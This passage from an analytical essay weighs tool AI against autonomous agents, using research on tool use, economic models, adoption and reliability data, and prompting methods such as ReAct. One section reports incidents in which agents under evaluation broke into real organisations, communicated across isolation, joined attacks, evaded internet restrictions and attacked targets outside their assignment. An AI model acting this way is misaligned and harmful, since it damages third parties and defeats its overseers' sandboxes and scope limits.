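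The researchers then traced individual answers and attributed 708 corrections to tool use, along with 250 cases where a right answer became wrong. Nearly half of the corrections came from retrieving facts, and more than a third from using code to measure or inspect an image. Nearly half of the new errors came from combining the evidence badly, and a quarter from choosing the wrong action. In about a tenth, the model kept thinking and never settled on an answer.

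The superset proof does not account for these 250 errors. Each model could have ignored its tools, and would have done better on these questions if it had. *ReVision* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared one large model with and without tools on 11,572 questions about images. Tools raised the model's accuracy on all six benchmarks but led it to miss some questions it had answered correctly without them.

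The ability to act sometimes makes a model's predictions worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a small experiment in which four models made numerical estimates on subjects including health and personality, and could choose to run up to five web searches per question. Overall, the models with search had a win rate of only 39.8% against the same models without it. Claude Sonnet's median error more than doubled. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four in this setting, seemed to benefit, and that result could easily be chance. The experiment suggests that models which already know a subject well don't reliably meet the first of Branwen's conditions, which is learning when not to search. But it used only 25 questions per dataset and little reasoning, so it doesn't show that search generally harms forecasts.

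Current agents also search less well than people. *MERRIN* (2026) reports that, on 50 questions from a benchmark of messy web searches, five undergraduates achieved 71.4% accuracy and the best agent set-up compared with them achieved 40.1%. Extra time helped the students but did little for the agents.

Code gives the clearest benefit. *BeyondBench* (2025) tested nine models with a calculator, code execution and web search, separately and together. Code execution helped most on every NP-complete task. These are puzzles where a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A model that writes a program can check thousands of possibilities without reasoning through each one.

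The benefit also seems to come from running the program, not just writing it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) let two models solve one step of a problem with code, then told them they could run nothing more. The working program and its output remained in view, but accuracy on what followed stayed below 1%, even when the models had chances to reflect and revise. When the models could run code on a harder version, the larger one often needed only one run, while the smaller one had to run its program, read the result and correct the program several times.

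Letting a model run code doesn't always help it more than letting it reason more. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that Python substantially helped OpenAI's o3 solve abstract grid puzzles presented as images, but that more reasoning helped more than Python when the puzzles were presented as text.

On balance, this evidence supports Branwen. Systems that can act answer many kinds of question better, although with frequent exceptions. However, the actions were searching, reading and calculating, which hardly change the world. Karnofsky's tool could query a search engine from a pre-set list, and the Scientist AI would leave such searches to the code around the predictor. A system may therefore be able to get most of these gains without being an agent that sends emails or spends money.

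### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Branwen that tools and agents have different specialties rather than competing with each other. He argues that the intelligence comes mostly from the pretrained language model, which he compares to a forklift that does the heavy lifting, with a light adapter on top that turns it into a chatbot or an agent. For a model like GPT-3.5, he estimates that the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computation. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits.

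His reason is that training a model to predict static data can use far more computation than training it by acting. In pretraining, the text already exists, and the network can learn from every token. A system that learns by acting has to wait to find out whether each action succeeded. Barak thinks nobody could train a model for trillions of steps that way. If intelligence grows with the computation used to build a model, as he assumes, then most of it must come from the pretrained part, which doesn't act. For example, nearly all the intelligence of a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would come from GPT-4's pretraining.

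His 99.9% figure describes an earlier generation of models, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning. More importantly, the share of computation spent on a type of training doesn't measure how much that training adds to a model's ability. A short period of training could teach a model to use knowledge it already has but would otherwise waste. DeepSeek's V4 Pro may be an example. Its two versions have the same model structure, and DeepSeek advertises the newer one as having greatly improved agentic capabilities. The newer version scored 5 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and nearly 12 points higher with them.

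The table above seems to support Barak's claim but doesn't properly test it. The scores without tools are between 71% and 88% of the scores with tools, so these systems don't need to act to answer most of the questions they get right. But taking away a model's tools doesn't turn it back into a pure predictor. Its developers may already have used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, and it keeps that training without the tools. A proper test would compare the pretrained model with the finished one, giving both the same tools and the same time to think.

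Even if Barak is entirely right about this, it doesn't show that tool AI can compete with agents, because he explains where most of a system's ability comes from and Branwen predicts which system will be better. If two companies have equally good predictors and one adds an inexpensive layer that raises its score by 10 points, customers who want correct answers will buy from that company. A thin layer makes this more likely because it costs less to add.

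Barak's argument does count against a different idea, that developers need to train a system to act before it can understand much about the world. A system can evidently learn a great deal from existing text. AlphaGo gained most from acting, but it did so in a game where it could generate unlimited experience, and few subjects allow that.

### General agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Here it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every combination of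 state, action and next state.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

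The proof works by giving the agent choices and watching what it does. For example, a robot might stand beside a button that sometimes lights a lamp, and have to pull one of two levers before pressing the button 100 times. If it pulls the left lever, it succeeds if the lamp lights at most 40 times, and if it pulls the right lever, it succeeds if the lamp lights more than 40 times. A competent robot pulls the lever that gives it the better chance, which is the left one if the lamp lights on 30% of presses. If the limit were 20 instead of 40, it would pull the right one. By varying the limit, an observer can find the point near 30 where the robot switches, and so estimate the probability without looking inside the robot.

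Richens and colleagues show that the error of such an estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a true probability of 0.3 and goals of depth 101, the estimate is off by at most 0.065 if the agent is perfect, and by at most 0.092 if it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. Making the goals about a hundred times deeper reduces both limits by a factor of ten. So even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can pursue very long sequences of sub-goals.

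They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from the agents' behaviour. The model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result doesn't apply to an agent that only tries to bring about the right state with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. The original theorem also assumed that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although an agent that randomises has to succeed at more than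 half the best possible rate. It also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

This result supports the less controversial half of Branwen's view, that an agent benefits from being good at prediction, but not the other half, that a predictor benefits from being an agent. If anything, it supports Barak's position, because it means training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, and Richens and colleagues note that the agent may not use it to plan.

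The converse of the theorem is false, since a system can have an excellent world model without being an agent. Planning uses a model to work out how to reach a goal, but the model doesn't supply the goal. A weather model that predicts floods is equally useful to someone who wants to prevent a flood and someone who wants to cause one.

Besides a goal and a model, a system needs a way to search for actions that reach the goal. Someone who knows exactly what each turn of a Rubik's cube does has a perfect model of the cube, but may still have no idea how to solve it without a way to search through the possible sequences of turns. A programmer can write this search as a separate piece of code.

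## How strong is the economic pull in practice, and what holds it back?

The practical value of agents depends on how well they work and how much checking they need. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, estimates how much the choice between tools and agents would matter to a whole economy. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about agents that don't exist yet.

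### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma compares two versions of an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can also do the work themselves, and companies can get more of them by buying computing hardware. The output Y of each economy is

Tool World: Y = K^α (A L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α (A (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, and α is capital's share of output, which he sets at 0.35. N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent is worth. L grows only as fast as the population, by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by the end, but N can grow as fast as companies can buy hardware to run agents.

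The two worlds differ in the same way in research, which raises A. A tool makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while each agent is an additional researcher worth 1 to 20 humans. In both worlds, new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Nobody knows the right values for many of these quantities, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation. He drew 1,000 random combinations of values from wide ranges and simulated both worlds with each one. For example, the share of output that society invests in AI hardware could range from 0.3% to 10%.

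On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was smaller, at 2.6 points. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, but only by about 0.1 points a year. In those runs, Agent World had little computing power and its agents were inefficient.

Sytsma variously puts Agent World at "nearly four times", three times and 3.6 times the size of Tool World by 2045, and his results table gives 3.55. These are all averages, pulled up by a few runs in which Agent World becomes larger by several orders of magnitude. Compounding the median growth rates instead gives (1.046/1.02)^20, or about 1.65, so in a typical run Agent World ends up roughly two-thirds larger than Tool World. That is still a large economic difference, but much smaller than the averages.

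We learn little from Agent World's win, because the model largely assumes it. Sytsma calls the result unsurprising, since he defined Tool World as limited by human population growth and Agent World as free of that limit. He also assumes that agents are perfect substitutes for people and that each is worth at least one average worker, although he grants that existing systems may be worth less. In his model, agents are safe and do what people want, and the economy adapts to them without disruption. The simulation therefore estimates how much faster an economy might grow if agents outproduce tools, without testing whether they do. The estimates range from hardly any faster to explosive growth. The most important quantity in the model is how many agents a given amount of hardware can run, and Sytsma says there is no direct evidence for it.

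One of his less noticed results suggests that the economic pull could be weak for a long time. Growth barely improves while agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, and rises sharply only when they make up more than 90%. By 2045, economies above 90% are growing faster than Tool World, but the report is inconsistent about the gap, which is given as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year on different pages. If this result is right, a country that hands over only some of its research to agents may gain little growth.

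Sytsma also calculates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output to make up for its slower growth until 2045. The lower figure is for the most cautious planner. He considers this a low bar if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe, so the same model could support a case for tools. But no company makes this calculation, because most of the risk falls on others. Companies base their decision on what agents do for the businesses that buy them.

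### What companies are buying

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the industry's shift towards agents. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser, and in May it released Codex, a coding agent.

It is hard to tell from developers' accounts how much of their income comes from agents, because customers often use the same subscription for chatting and for delegating work. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives a figure for the end of July that includes both. But when Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put the annualised revenue of its coding agent, Claude Code, at more than $2.5 billion, out of a total of $14 billion. The Claude Code figure leaves out agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, so the share of revenue that depends on agents was probably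 higher.

Usage has grown too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Outside software, companies are moving more slowly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Chatbots, which mostly advise, are still far more common. Across all respondents, 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots, compared with about 20% for agents.

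In the same survey, only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before, even though 80% thought AI had made them personally more productive. About one in five said that running costs had limited their use of AI. These are opinions rather than audited figures, but managers who had just paid for agents would be unlikely to underrate them.

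Buying an agent also doesn't necessarily mean leaving it to work alone. In early 2026, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the study. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. They then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

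People grant more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%. But the newsletter Latent Space points out that experienced users also interrupt it almost twice as often. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which is closer to Drexler's monitoring than to giving up control.

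*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by the Greek Courier, reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times staff intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, noting that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete some tasks that take a person nearly 5 hours, while even very long turns last only about 42 minutes. However, the first figure is a person's working time and the second is the agent's. An agent may need much less than 42 minutes to do five hours of human work, so the gap between what agents could do alone and what people let them do may be smaller than it looks.

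### More code than people can review

The best evidence on whether delegation is worthwhile comes from programming, where companies keep detailed records of who did what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it becomes part of the product.

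The company reached its target only in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase could have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use.

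He and colleagues also checked whether developers had gamed the target. The typical pull request got larger, and the extra ones included more new features and bug fixes, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The size of the effect is less certain, because developers chose when to start using AI, and two other statistical methods gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. AI raised output by about 12% in older code and 44% in newer code. The researchers consider the company close to a best case because it was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending.

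That spending rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026 for Claude Code alone. If AI accounts for the increase from about 30 pull requests a month to 44, the company paid roughly $60 in computing costs for each additional pull request. This is little compared with a developer's salary, and the time needed to check the work mattered more.

The company's pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from 19% to 84%. When people did review AI-written changes, approval took about 20% longer than for other changes of the same size by the same author.

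This is what we would expect from the argument about slow human overseers. The company had made writing code much faster, its reviewers couldn't keep up, and it let a growing share of the work go ahead without them. This doesn't seem to have caused obvious failures. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures would miss security holes, or code that nobody understands when it needs changing two years later.

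*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp of software engineers that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains, and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM is in the first camp and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Few companies seem to have gone that far, but when tired reviewers approve changes without reading them, a company can end up with little real human review even though nobody decided to stop it.

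Pull requests are only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all the available kinds of tool raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, but raised the number of projects that developers worked on by only 50% and the number of finished releases by only 30%.

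The agents that work most independently contributed less than those that work alongside a developer. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised commits by about 36%. Agents that work alongside a developer added 109%, and agents that work alone until they finish added 34%. For releases, autocomplete and the interactive agents account for about 10 and 20 points of the 30-point increase, leaving almost nothing for the agents that work alone. However, the method counts only the output that those agents produce themselves, and a person usually publishes a release. The data also stop at the end of 2025.

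Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity, and inputs that are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, have an elasticity of zero. To see what 0.25 means, suppose a finished product needs code C and human effort H in equal measure:

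output = (½C^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 implies an exponent of −3. If C and H both start at 1 and C doubles, output rises by 21%. If C becomes ten times larger, output rises by 26%, and more code won't raise the gain above 26%. The equal weights are invented, but there is always such a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1. In Sytsma's Agent World, by contrast, enough agents can make up for any shortage of people. He acknowledges that growth would be considerably slower if people and agents turned out to be complements.

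Buyers may not want all the additional software either. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared on most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four. People may need time to discover good apps, or the additional apps may not be very good.

These results suggest that delegation produces value, but much less than the amount of code would imply. Companies may still want to reduce human oversight. When a reviewer limits a whole company's output, the company would gain most from replacing that person, so this bottleneck is a reason to build agents that need less review. Whether the company can do without the reviewer depends on how often the agents are wrong.

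### Small errors over long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds reliable. If a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it and mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it will fail a 100-step task almost two times out of three. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to get about 99.8% of the steps right. An agent can therefore do well in a short demonstration and still often fail at a job that takes all day.

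The same arithmetic makes reliability very valuable. A user might hardly notice in a single step that the error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, but over 100 steps the success rate rises from 37% to 61%. The agent can also handle tasks twice as long at any given success rate.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, provides the usual data on how long a task models can complete. It times people doing tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. It then estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly 5 hours. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was only 27 minutes.

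If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would be about an hour and a half, more than three times what METR measured. The model's success rate therefore falls more gradually with task length than this assumption implies, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

Part of the explanation is that a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. A model can fail a ten-minute task that includes something it can't do, yet complete a ten-hour task made up of things it does well. Mistakes therefore cluster in certain tasks instead of being spread randomly. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 100 steps each and makes ten mistakes in each of ten tasks, but none in the other 90. It gets 99% of the steps right and completes 90% of the tasks, instead of the 37% expected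 if each step had an independent 1% chance of failure.

Agents can also fix their own mistakes, as when a coding agent sees a test fail and corrects the bug it introduced. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes 0.999^100, or about 90%, of its 100-step tasks. This works only where something reveals the mistake. Tests can reveal bugs, but an agent that misunderstands what a customer wants may not find out until the customer complains, and by then it may have done a lot of work based on that misunderstanding.

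Horizons have grown quickly since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the longest its tasks can reliably measure. METR didn't consider its June figure for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

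Even an 80% success rate is too low for many businesses. In the earlier invoice-sized example, where each failure lost $300, the unsupervised agent had to succeed on more than 90% of tasks to make dismissing the supervisor worthwhile. A 50% horizon is useful to someone who can easily check the result and throw away the failures, as programmers often can. This probably explains much of why companies have adopted agents more in software than in the rest of the economy.

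### Agents that went too far

Time horizons reflect agents' failures to finish tasks. Agents can also take unauthorised actions to complete a task, whether or not they succeed, and in 2026 this began to take up a lot of developers' time.

In July, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A week later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it during an evaluation of their hacking abilities (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR investigated independently and reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

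Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and according to *Path to Astra* (2026), it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and use of its most capable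 models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

A few days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company had planned to release it to the public in October. Reuters described the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

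Political attention followed. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. On 4 October, President Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", and the next day New York's city council questioned people from the AI companies about the risks. OpenAI has said it will resume the paused training only once it is confident in additional safeguards.

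These incidents happened in evaluations and training, not while agents were working for ordinary customers, so they don't show how often a company's invoicing agent will break into somebody's computers. But they are evidence that an agent's worst outcome can be much worse than an unfinished task. This raises the loss from a failure in the break-even calculation, which makes a human supervisor more valuable. Such a loss is also harder to plan for than an unpaid invoice, because a company can't estimate the cost of an action it hasn't imagined.

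### Away from agents, or towards better ones?

Developers could respond to such costs by selling predictors and tools instead of agents, but so far they have mostly kept agents and spent more on controlling them. After the July breach, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, restarted its largest training run and released Astra within a week. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but it is still an agent. On 30 September, during OpenAI's second pause, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first. Business Today headlined its report *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

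The incidents don't appear to have scared off investors. The day after news of the shelved release, Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation far above March's $852 billion. This is weak evidence about agents in particular, because OpenAI's investors are also buying into its chatbot business. But OpenAI would have struggled to ask for such a price if investors had expected the incidents to end the market for agents.

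Developers have a commercial reason to make their agents more reliable rather than give them up. A developer that dropped them would lose its coding customers to competitors. If it instead halved its agents' error rate, it could offer those customers agents that handle tasks twice as long. Developers also don't bear the full cost of their agents' failures. Hugging Face paid for part of the July breach, and the White House accord doesn't require developers to cover such damage.

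The pauses still matter, because a company that can't train or run its best models with tools for several weeks loses some of the speed it wanted from agents. They would matter more if overreach increased with ability, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), The Next Web described tests by the AI Security Institute. With its protections against misuse switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, without anyone asking it to. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the protections might have prevented some of Astra's attacks. But if stronger agents do overreach more often, developers will have to improve their safeguards faster than their models just to keep the risk where it is. OpenAI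 failed to do this with GPT-6.1 Astra and couldn't sell the agent it had paid to train.

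## How much agency can be had by prompting and scaffolding a predictor?

Developers can also try to build an agent without training one, by prompting a text predictor and putting it in a scaffold. This costs very little, and developers built many early language-model agents this way.

### Why a text predictor can act

People usually write because they want something, such as a refund, a job or a working program. A network that predicts how a text continues will do better if it can work out what the author believes and wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe this, so the network can't just repeat a common sentence and has to guess what else such a person would believe.

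Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. The articles the network then generated split about evenly between the three kinds of author. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind, 89% of its output fitted that kind.

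The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, since one article could contradict the next. But it could write as a particular author once something specified which one. In a real language model, the prompt can specify the author. Andreas cites an experiment that used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", it answered 58%, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories, less than 20%. None of the prompts contained the facts needed to answer the questions.

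A prompt can supply a goal in the same way. For example, a coding agent's model can predict what a competent engineer would type next. This works whether or not the model itself has that goal.

Even when prompted to answer as Professor Smith, the model got 42% of the questions wrong, and Andreas doesn't think that prompting is enough for robust agents. The models of 2022 could process only a few thousand tokens at a time and had no way to form long-term memories. Planning can also require searching through many branches, which a network can't generally do in the fixed amount of computation it spends on each token. A model can partly get around this by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back.

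### The observe-reason-act loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined written reasoning with actions, using Google's language model PaLM-540B without changing its weights. For questions that required looking things up, the code accepted three commands: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish with an answer. The prompt contained six worked examples written by hand.

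In one example, the model has to find the elevation of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. It first writes a thought, which is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area and then find its elevation. It then writes a command to search for "Colorado orogeny". The code fetches the start of the Wikipedia page, adds it to the text and calls the model again.

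The passage doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the model writes a thought noting this and a command to look up that phrase. The code returns a sentence saying that the sector extends into the High Plains. The model then searches for "High Plains", and the code returns a notice that the name refers to two regions. The model selects the one in the United States in its next thought, and the code fetches a passage that gives an elevation of 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The model then writes a command to finish with that answer, and the code ends the loop.

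The model handles every step here that takes judgement, including recovering from the ambiguous name. The code only recognises commands, stops the model after each one, fetches text and calls the model again. Without the stop, a text predictor would go on to generate a plausible but false Wikipedia passage.

In reinforcement learning notation, the model is a policy π(a | c), where a is an action and the context c is the record of everything so far. Yao and colleagues added thoughts to the list of possible actions. A thought changes the context from which the model chooses its next action, but nothing in the outside world.

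This worked surprisingly well. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. Each ReAct prompt contained only two examples, while an older system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task succeeded in 37%. In a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with about 29% for trained systems and 60% for human experts.

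On one set of Wikipedia questions, though, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% the same model scored by reasoning without searches. Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of the ReAct failures they sampled there to bad reasoning. Often the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and couldn't get out of the loop. On the same questions, two smaller versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct than with any of the three simpler prompts.

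Reasoning may also contribute less to these successes than it seems to. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that performance in tasks like ALFWorld depended mainly on how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt performance. If so, the people who wrote the examples had already done some of the planning.

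### Asking for a high score

A prompt can also specify success as a number. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a predictor on records of games and simulated robots. Each record listed the total reward still to come, the state and the action at every step. The network learned to predict the action from the rest. To use it, they entered a high total, ran the predicted action, subtracted any reward received from the total and asked for the next action.

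Suppose people wandered at random through a town and lost one point for each step until they reached the museum. Some walks from the station took three steps and others took twenty. If we give the network a score of −3, it predicts the turn that people took on the three-step walks. It can find a short route even though none of the recorded walkers was looking for one.

Chen and colleagues saw this in a game where the player must pick up a key, pass through an empty room and then open a door. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, while a network that imitated the same attempts without the scores succeeded only 1.6% of the time.

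The method goes wrong when high scores in the records came from luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game with three actions, each of which the recorded players chose equally often. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses. The third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. If we ask for a score of 1, the network chooses the first gamble with probability

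(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

A predictor prompted for a score of 1 takes the gamble a third of the time and the safe action the rest of the time. The gamble averages −2.5 and the safe action scores 1, so the predictor's average score is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1, or about −0.17. More data won't help, because the records that match a score of 1 include the gamble's wins but none of its losses. Paster and colleagues fixed this by grouping records by what the player did and labelling each record with its group's average score. Their version always took the safe action.

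It is also risky to ask for a score that hardly anyone in the records achieved. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that

requested score − expected score ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here H is the number of steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, and α is the share of records that achieved the requested score. With 10 steps, ε of 0.001 and α of 10%, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one record in a thousand achieved the score, the limit rises to about 100 points, more than the 10 available, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The method may still work in such cases. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues asked for more than the best score in their data and sometimes got it.

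The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a different problem, called stitching, as the method's central limitation. Suppose one driver goes quickly from home to the station and then gets lost, while another wanders to the station and then drives quickly to the airport. The two good halves make a fast route from home to the airport, but no driver in the data took it. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value of individual steps can combine the halves. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that a predictor that conditions on whole-trip scores can't do so in general, even with unlimited data.

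Prompts written in words probably have similar weaknesses. A model that continues the diary of a very successful investor may recommend reckless bets, because many of the investors who got rich from such bets were lucky. If a prompt asks for the work of a scientist far better than any who has lived, the training text contains no examples of such work. Prompting is therefore a good way to get the abilities of the people who wrote the training text, but a much less reliable way to get abilities beyond theirs.

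### Loops and pipelines

In 2023, hobbyists and start-ups wrapped GPT-4 in loops far more ambitious than ReAct's. The best known, AutoGPT, let the model write its own list of sub-tasks and work through them with little supervision. These agents attracted a lot of attention but rarely finished anything substantial. They tended to repeat themselves, lose track of the goal and run up bills, much as we would expect when small errors accumulate and the model can't reliably detect them.

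*Agentless* (2024) took the opposite approach to repairing software. Its code always went through the same three phases: find the faulty part of the program, write possible repairs, and test them. The model filled in the content of each phase but never decided what to do next. This pipeline fixed 96 of 300 real bugs, or 32%, at about $0.70 per bug. It outperformed every open-source agent in the paper's comparison, and OpenAI used it to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

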